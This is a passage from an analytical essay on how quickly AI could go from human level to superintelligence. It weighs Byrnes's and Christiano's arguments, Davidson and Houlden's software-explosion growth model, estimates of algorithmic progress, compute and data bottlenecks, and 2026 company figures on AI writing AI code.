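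His evidence is the human cortex, which consists of about 100 million repeating units with roughly six layers each. Byrnes thinks that these units all use more or less the same general learning method. The design is simple enough to fit in the genome, and it evolved long before farming or science existed for it to learn. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do, but none has led to a simulation that can do what the cortex does. So there is at least one very powerful learning method that nobody has yet written as a program.

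Byrnes guesses that an AI using such a method could think at human level and speed on about one gaming GPU, and that training it would take less than a thousandth of the computation that developers used for language models in 2022. If that means a thousandth of 10^25 FLOP, Cannell's guess for GPT-4, training would take 10^22 FLOP. A brain performs that much computation in a billion seconds, at the low end of Carlsmith's range. Eight H100s at peak speed could do it in two weeks.

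He also thinks that getting from the first impressive version to superintelligence would take very little research, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years. He contrasts this with the scenario in *AI 2027*, where the same step takes millions of person-years. He estimates that it would take zero to two years, and he doesn't rule out it happening within a single training run. AI wouldn't need to improve itself for this to happen, although self-improvement could speed up the last part.

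His reason is that a language model gets most of its ability by imitating human text. This makes it useful early but, he thinks, leaves it without a clear way past existing human knowledge. A brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself from the beginning, as AlphaZero did with Go. Reaching human level would be most of the work, and the same method could then take it further with a larger network, faster chips and many copies that share what they learn.

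Although Byrnes and Cannell reach different conclusions, both see the cortex as a general-purpose learner with a fairly simple design, and neither's argument depends on brains being wasteful. Cannell thinks AI researchers have already rediscovered the brain's method and Byrnes thinks they haven't, a disagreement that the physics of brain efficiency can't resolve.

The existence of the brain is strong evidence that a better method is possible, but weak evidence for Byrnes's figure of 30 person-years. Language models also have a core simple enough to explain in a short guide, yet they took many years of research to reach their present level. Byrnes's view that language models can't get much further has become harder to defend since 2025. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 count against it, though those games last only minutes, whereas Byrnes's own test is whether an AI could found a company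 and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help.

### Whether weaker versions come first

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects weaker versions of any powerful method to arrive before the strong one. If a far better way to build AI were within reach, someone would already have found a mediocre form of it, and companies would have invested in improving it for the profits. By the time a superintelligent version arrived, slightly worse ones would already have changed the economy. He expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

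On this view, there may be a large efficiency gap, but many developers will close it in small steps over several years, so no single step will look like a takeoff.

Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs in very profitable technologies are rare. But a solution can be short and still take a very long time to find. He gives a few examples of good ideas that people could have had much earlier, such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture that was still unproved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize.

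Byrnes expects a brain-like AI that has reached human level to benefit from larger networks, higher speed and many copies. On Christiano's view, developers could use these advantages earlier to make up for a weaker version's shortcomings, so the AI would reach human level with them already in use. Byrnes replies that something would have to slow progress for years between the first impressive version and superintelligence, and he can't see what. Researchers stuck on a detail could look for the answer in some 100,000 papers about how the brain works.

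His best answer is that weaker versions will exist without attracting attention. Language models are already so useful that a new method would seem irrelevant until it could do something they can't. But developers could combine a half-finished method with a language model and sell the result, which would make its early stages useful and visible. Christiano's expectation has been right more often in the history of technology. It could still be wrong if the new method is useless until nearly complete, which nobody can check before the method exists.

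### A thousandfold gain

Suppose that an AI project needs 1,000 times more effective compute to get from human level to far beyond it. More computation and better software can each supply part of this, as long as the two factors multiply to 1,000. If effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, the time this takes is

years = ln 1,000 / ln *g*.

Epoch AI found that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If a project kept buying the same share of new chips, the computing power it bought would grow at that rate. The assumed software gain is threefold each year, but the true rate is very uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that existing estimates differ by a factor of ten. The last column of the table assumes that AI researchers make software progress ten times faster.

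| Route to a thousandfold gain | Software at the usual pace | Software ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 6.3 years | 7.5 months |
| New chips alone | 7.5 years | 7.5 years |
| Software and new chips together | 3.4 years | 7 months |
| Ten times as many existing chips at once, the rest from software | 4.2 years | 5 months |

At the usual pace of software progress, new chips nearly halve the time, but they save only about two weeks once software progress is ten times faster. The practical reason, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), is that developers can use a better AI for research almost immediately, while better hardware requires years of manufacturing and construction.

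Power would also limit growth from new chips alone. At 2025 efficiency, a thousand times the world's AI chips would need 30 terawatts, more than eight times the electricity the world now generates. A small project could grow a thousandfold even if the world's stock stayed the same, but only by taking over other people's chips. A project with 17,100 H100s would need the entire 2026 stock. One that already had 1% of the stock could grow at most 100-fold this way, so the leading developers have less to gain from it than a small team does.

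With software alone, progress would have to be about 75 times faster than usual to finish in a month, and about 330 times faster to finish in a week. Training time would matter more at that speed. If the gain came in three tenfold steps and each needed a three-week training run, the runs alone would take nine weeks. A takeoff within days would need much shorter runs, or methods that improve a trained network without retraining it from scratch.

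### Necessary, sufficient or neither

A sudden takeoff, however defined, doesn't require a large efficiency gap between brains and the best attainable system. If AI reaches human ability while still learning much less efficiently than a brain, catching up with the brain's efficiency can provide all the room needed for a jump.

The gap between AI and the best attainable system matters more, especially if "sudden" means days. An AI can't get many new chips in that time, so nearly all the gain has to come from software. If going far beyond human level takes 1,000 times more effective compute, the AI's software must have room to become nearly 1,000 times more efficient. The required gap could be much smaller if a modest increase in computation can greatly increase ability, as the comparison between humans and apes might suggest.

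A large software gap would help a takeoff that lasts several months, but it is less essential. A developer could gain a factor of ten without better algorithms by renting more chips or moving chips from serving customers to research. A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* expected software to improve by about two orders of magnitude over 6 to 12 months before slow hardware changes held it back. Cannell's argument is much weaker against a takeoff that takes months than against one that takes hours. New chips could supply the whole thousandfold gain over seven or eight years, but few people would call that sudden.

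A large gap isn't enough for a sudden takeoff under any of these definitions. AI was even further from the brain's abilities in the 1990s than it is now, and no takeoff followed, because nobody knew how to close the gap and AI couldn't help find a way. A sudden takeoff also requires that AI can do most of the research itself, and that research speeds up faster than discoveries get harder to make. In Tadepalli's simulations, which hold chips and human researchers fixed, progress became self-sustaining in 49% of cases.

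## Growth models and measured progress: could the gap be crossed quickly?

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) presents a simple model of whether AI research would speed up faster than discoveries get harder to make. The model starts when an AI company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast. From then on, the company's computing power stays fixed and only its software improves.

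The model measures software by how much research it can do. Software doubles when the same chips can run twice as many copies of the AI, or when each copy becomes twice as useful. The central number, *r*, is how many times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose a field has had 1,000 person-years of research so far. Then *r* is 1 if another 1,000 would double software, and 2 if they would quadruple it.

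Once AI does the research, each doubling of software also doubles the research workforce. When *r* is 1, the next doubling takes twice as much work as the last, so the doubled workforce finishes it in the same time. When *r* is above 1, the workforce grows faster than the work required, so each doubling is quicker than the last. When *r* is below 1, each doubling is slower.

Twice as many researchers don't usually get twice as much done, however. They duplicate one another's work, and their experiments need computation, which is fixed in this model. A second number, *p*, allows for this. If the workforce suddenly doubled, the pace of progress would rise by a factor of 2^*p*. With *S* for the level of software, the model becomes

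growth rate of software ∝ *S*^*p* × *S*^(−*p*/*r*).

The first factor is the larger workforce and the second is the growing difficulty of discoveries. It follows that

time for next doubling = time for last doubling × 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1)).

### Two values of r

Davidson and Houlden's middle estimate for *p* is 0.3. They assume that software doubled every three months before AI took over the research, and their middle estimate is that progress then becomes eight times faster, so the first doubling takes about 11 days. The next table applies the rule with *r* at 0.7 and at 1.5.

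| Doubling | Days if *r* = 0.7 | Days if *r* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| Second | 12.5 | 10.6 |
| Third | 13.6 | 9.9 |
| Fourth | 14.9 | 9.3 |
| First 10 together | 176 | 85 |
| First 24 together | 917 | 138 |

Software recently doubled four times a year and, by assumption, contributed half of all AI progress, with the rest coming from more computation. Three years of progress at that pace is therefore equivalent to 24 software doublings. These take two and a half years when *r* is 0.7, nine months when *r* is 1 and the pace stays constant, and four and a half months when *r* is 1.5. The initial eightfold speed-up is thus enough to compress three years of progress into one, even without further acceleration.

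With *r* fixed at 1.5, the doublings shrink so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 170 days. To avoid this, Davidson and Houlden set a ceiling on software and lower *r* by the same amount at each doubling, so that it reaches zero at the ceiling. If *r* starts at 1.5, it falls to 1 a third of the way to the ceiling, and progress slows from there. The pace peaks at about 1.75 times its starting value if the ceiling is 40 doublings away, and at about three times if it is 80 doublings away.

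### The forecast and its inputs

Davidson and Houlden ran many simulations with inputs drawn at random from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up when AI takes over research | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| *r* at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| *p* | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

They conclude that such an explosion "will probably (~60%) compress >3 years of AI progress into <1 year". They give about a 20% chance that it compresses more than ten years into one, and about a 40% chance that it compresses three years into four months. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so three years of progress is a thousandfold gain, the same size as in the earlier comparison of software and chips. These probabilities assume that AI has already automated the research, that nobody pauses for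 safety checks or legal review, and that further increases in effective compute improve AI as much as past increases did.

The ceiling hardly affects the three-year result, because even the lowest ceiling leaves room for six years of progress. It strongly affects the ten-year result, because all distances to the ceiling between 6 and 16 years of progress are equally likely in the simulations, so 40% of them don't have room for ten years of progress, whatever the other inputs are. Raising the top of the range by six orders of magnitude adds roughly ten percentage points to the chance of ten years of progress in one year.

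Davidson and Houlden start their estimate of *r* with computer vision, where training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers. They double this to 2.8 because a more efficient training method also makes it possible to train a more capable AI. They raise it to 4 to include improvements made after the first stage of training. Then they lower it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer look for methods that work only on larger hardware, and to 1.2 because discoveries would have become harder by the time AI takes over the research.

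Most of these adjustments are guesses. If the estimate of 1.2 is too high by a fifth, progress doesn't accelerate. The range allows for this, since *r* starts below 1 in about 40% of the simulations, so we can't use the model to judge whether a self-accelerating takeoff is likely without much better evidence about *r*.

Training time makes little difference to the model's results. In a variant where training runs must get shorter as progress speeds up, the company uses some of its software gains to train faster, so software has to double about six times, instead of five, before the pace of progress doubles. The chance of three years' progress in one year stays at nearly 60%.

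### How much room there is above human learning

The estimate of the ceiling starts from human learning. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) compares the 10^24 FLOP of a human lifetime with 10^29 FLOP for training a future GPT-6. If each of GPT-6's computations were as useful as one of a person's, it would learn five orders of magnitude less efficiently than people do. Adding 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for improvements on human learning gives 9 to 15 in total. Davidson and Houlden, whose growth model Forethought also published, assume a training run of 10^28 FLOP and allow 2 to 6 orders of magnitude for the gap between AI and human learning, so their total is 6 to 16.

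The 10^29 FLOP figure assumes that training computation grows as much from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it did from GPT-2 to GPT-4. But automating research may take far more or far less computation than training GPT-6. Grok 4's training run, the largest with a published estimate, was 200 times smaller than 10^29 FLOP. If a run that size could automate research, the AI would be 2.7 orders of magnitude behind human learning, and the total would be about 7 to 13. Carlsmith's range for the brain's computation could move the total by another two orders of magnitude in either direction.

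The room beyond human learning is even less certain. Davidson and Houlden build it from seven possible gains:

| Improvement on human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Enough experience for a network as large as the brain | 10 to 100,000 times |
| More time spent on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
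| Combining the best of human genetic variation | 3 to 10 times |
| A fundamentally better learning method | 3 to 30 times |
| Better communication between copies | 3 to 10 times |

Together these total 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden consider the top of this range extreme and suspect that some gains overlap, so they reduce it to 10.

The first gain is potentially the largest, but it depends on how the brain's data is counted. It comes from applying the rule of 20 tokens per parameter to the brain. If a synapse counts as a parameter and each second of life as one piece of data, a brain has 10^14 parameters but only 10^9 pieces of data by the age of 30, so by this rule it is far too large for its experience. But one piece of data per second is an arbitrary choice. Cannell's estimate of what the eyes send to the brain comes to about 10^15 tokens by the same age, or 10 per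 synapse, which is close to the recommended ratio and would leave almost none of the gain.

This gain would also reduce data efficiency. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, 10^24 FLOP is enough to train a network with about 90 billion parameters on 1.8 trillion tokens. That is 1,800 times as much data as Davidson and Houlden assume a person gets in 30 years.

Multiplying separate estimates can also exaggerate the total. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured several improvements to language models one at a time and then all together. The separate gains multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but the combined gain was a factor of 7.9.

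No measured improvement in training efficiency comes close to ten orders of magnitude. The largest that Davidson and Houlden cite is about two orders of magnitude in three years, for models as good as GPT-2. That evidence isn't decisive, because it measures how much less computation developers need to reach an old level of ability. The ability they could get from a fixed amount of computation, which is what the ceiling concerns, may have more room to grow.

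Forethought also sees much more room for growth in hardware, with about six orders of magnitude from better chips and five from making more of them using energy available on Earth. These gains would come too slowly to matter in a takeoff that lasts months.

### How fast software has improved

Software has contributed about as much to progress as hardware in some older areas of computing. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) describes a comparison of programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. New programs on 20-year-old computers solved about as many problems as 20-year-old programs on new computers.

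For language models, progress is usually measured by how quickly the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several estimates. The last column below shows how long a thousandfold gain would take at each rate.

| What the estimate covers | Gain in efficiency per year | Years for a thousandfold gain |
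|---|---|---|
| First stage of training, small networks | 1.5 times | 17 |
| First stage of training, largest networks | 2.5 times | 7.5 |
| First stage of training, many models up to 2023 | 3 times | 6.3 |
| All stages, 2025 estimate | 3.5 times | 5.5 |
| All stages, 2026 estimate | 10 times | 3 |

The estimates differ partly because some cover only the first stage of training, which leaves out reinforcement learning and other later improvements. Developers have disclosed little about their training computation since 2024, so recent estimates depend on guesses about how much each model used. Some of the measured gain may also have come from better training data, which researchers may be unable to keep improving in the same way.

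Another difficulty is that tests soon become too easy for new models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 tests to put them all on one scale. Their formula is

score = σ(*a*(*C* − *D*))

where *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the test's difficulty, *a* is how sharply scores rise with ability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. Two models can be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests they took.

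By this measure, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The estimate of software progress based on it is higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. A single scale can reveal a general acceleration, though not that a model is strong at coding and weak at images. Epoch AI uses a rescaled version of the measure for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

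### Gains that appear only at large scale

According to an earlier estimate, language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace this gain to particular inventions. They removed well-known improvements one at a time from a small transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, and measured how much more computation it then needed. Together, these improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of 10. Improvements described in other research contributed less than another factor of 10, so the total gain for small networks was less than 100-fold.

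The transformer seems to account for much of the remaining gain, and it helps more as computation grows. It needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM, an earlier type of network, to reach one level of loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to the larger training runs of 2017 suggests it would need about 77 times less. The other change that helped more at large scale was switching from Kaplan and colleagues' advice on how to balance network size against the amount of training text to Hoffmann and colleagues' advice.

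Gundlach and colleagues can account for a 3,360-fold gain with these two changes and several smaller ones. The two changes contribute 88% of the gain, measured in orders of magnitude. These figures depend on a long extrapolation, since the largest network in their scaling experiments had only 29 million parameters.

If they are right, measured software progress can continue for years without any new ideas. Suppose a method's advantage over an older one grows tenfold whenever computation grows a thousandfold. Training computation has grown about 4.1-fold a year, so the measured gain would rise by 4.1^(1/3), or 1.6-fold, every year from scaling alone.

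A takeoff driven by software alone would lose this source of progress, because computation would stay fixed. In a 2026 essay on data bottlenecks, Forethought accepts that software might improve only half as fast without growth in training computation. This would halve *r* and "could very plausibly block" an explosion. The rates for small and large networks in the table of estimates suggest a similar reduction, since progress of 1.5-fold a year is 44% as fast as 2.5-fold on a logarithmic scale.

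Davidson and Houlden had already lowered *r* from 3 to 1.7 for this reason, so halving their final middle estimate to 0.6, well below the threshold of 1, would count most of the effect twice. If they had instead halved *r* from 3 to 1.5 at that earlier step, their final estimate would have been about 1.0, almost exactly at the threshold.

Developers may also have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected their budgets to keep growing. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an AI with a fixed amount of computation would have reason to look for different methods. Finding them could keep *r* higher than the historical record suggests, but many academic laboratories already try to get more from small runs, and nobody knows how many such methods there are to find.

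### Computation for experiments

The AI systems in Davidson and Houlden's model supply 900 times as much research labour as the people they replace, yet their middle estimate is that software progress becomes only eight times faster. Most of the difference comes from the fixed amount of computation for experiments. In their simplest calculation, the pace grows as the researchers' speed to the power 0.5 and as their number to the power 0.3, which gives

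30^0.5 × 30^0.3 ≈ 15.

Estimates based on AI researchers' opinions were 10, 21 and 28. Davidson and Houlden chose 8 partly because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easier improvements.

This calculation assumes that more thinking can always partly make up for missing computation. But if every useful experiment needs a fixed amount of computation, extra researchers will soon be left waiting for it. Experiments already take up most of the computation that developers use for research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research computation in 2024.

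A common reply is that better researchers waste less computation because they can test ideas on smaller networks, catch mistakes before a run starts and stop unpromising runs early. AI researchers surveyed by forecasters estimated that having a tenth of the computation would slow them down by about 40%. That suggests they could adapt well, but it is a guess about a tenfold change, and the model assumes a 900-fold increase in labour. Cunningham and colleagues describe an inconclusive attempt to measure from company data how well labour can replace computation.

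Present AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, can also stop finding improvements. In a test described by Cunningham and colleagues, an agent tried to speed up the training of a small language model. It found some improvements cheaply, but its progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. People working on the same problem could keep making progress, at an estimated $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples but takes only the low-hanging ones. The agent's results come from a single run, and a more capable agent might get further before stalling.

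### Data

In its essay, Forethought argues that a shortage of data would slow a software explosion but not stop it from accelerating. Software progress means getting the same ability from less computation and less data, and researchers can use the same data in many experiments. So the amount of data doesn't have to grow exponentially.

The essay identifies two more serious problems, the first of which it calls a "paradigm tax". Today's models have learned a great deal about transformers from the millions of articles, answers and programs people have written about them. If an AI invented a replacement for the transformer, no such material would exist, and later AI systems might learn the new method less well than the old one. They could generate their own examples and train on them, but that takes time and computation.

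The second problem is the quality of training data. Developers now pay experts to demonstrate difficult tasks, and build training exercises from human-written software. An AI already better than the experts would have to produce better examples than any that exist. It could think about each one for longer, or set problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. Both methods work, but they take more resources than copying an expert.

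Forethought expects these problems to lengthen each step by about the same proportion. Suppose AI would otherwise need four months to get from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If each step takes 50% longer, the first takes six months and the second takes six weeks, so progress still accelerates. In the model, this would lower the pace but leave *r* unchanged.

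That holds only if the handicap is about the same at every step. If each new invention is less like anything people have written about than the last, the handicap could grow, and *r* would fall. Even a constant handicap could determine whether a takeoff counts as sudden. Forethought would be surprised if data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long. But if *r* is 1, halving the pace means that three years of progress takes 18 months instead of nine.

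The essay also accepts that a lack of data could delay the start. There is plenty of computer code to learn from but far less material showing how good researchers choose which problems to work on.

An AI that was good at research would still have to learn other jobs. Forethought suggests having 1,000 people in each occupation record their work for four months, which would provide more than 300 years of experience per occupation. This would be enough only if AI could by then learn from experience about as efficiently as people do, and Forethought expects the software explosion to bring AI to that level.

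### Evidence from the laboratories in 2026

AI companies report that their models now do much of their programming. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes employees moving from copying short pieces of code out of chatbots to using agents that can write entire files. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that, by Anthropic's count, its Claude models write 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before it introduced its coding agent. The amount of code each engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

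OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used for running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. A company chart described by Willison (2026) shows its median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

All these figures are self-reported, and none of them directly measures how fast AI improves. Spending is an input, and more code doesn't necessarily mean better research. Anthropic also compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, which is a more direct test of research quality. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025.

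Cunningham and colleagues calculated how strong the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be for progress to accelerate without more chips or people. They multiply three quantities:

(growth of software efficiency ÷ growth of research effort) × (increase in research effort per point of ability) × (points of ability gained from better software) > 1

Ability here means a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They set the first quantity to 1, because software efficiency and research effort both seem to have tripled each year. They estimate the third at about 6.5, the number of points the score rises when software efficiency grows 2.7-fold (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale). The second quantity must then be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point has to make AI research about 15% more productive.

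To estimate the actual figure, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Engineers at Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive. If all of that came from the 16 points, each point added

4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 9%.

This is below the threshold, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be growing.

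The conclusion depends on how fast software has been improving. The next table gives the threshold for other rates in their collection, under the same assumption that research effort tripled each year.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Required increase in research productivity per point |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times | 15% |
| 10 times | 7% |

If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, the reported 9% would be enough. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold productivity gain behind that figure is very likely too high. In a survey by METR, a research organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Spread over the same 16 points, that is 2 to 4% per point, below all three thresholds. Faster software progress may also reflect faster growth in research effort, which would raise the threshold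 again.

Two of the economists who worked on the calculation call it "very loose" in a note (METR, 2026), and they don't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. This is partly because each point may not have the same effect. A model that can run a whole experiment saves a researcher far more time than one that can write occasional lines of code.

An acceleration could also start and then stop. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's computation to zero, training would still use half as much computation as before, and further progress would depend on the process AI couldn't improve. AI might also become much better at tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as speeding up code, without improving as quickly at choosing research questions or running a business.

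A rapid rise in AI ability wouldn't by itself show that progress had become self-amplifying. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which more productive research speeds up progress without affecting whether it amplifies itself. Self-amplifying progress can also begin before anyone notices an acceleration, and it can end when research becomes harder. When companies share improvements, progress across the industry can become self-amplifying even if no company could achieve this alone.
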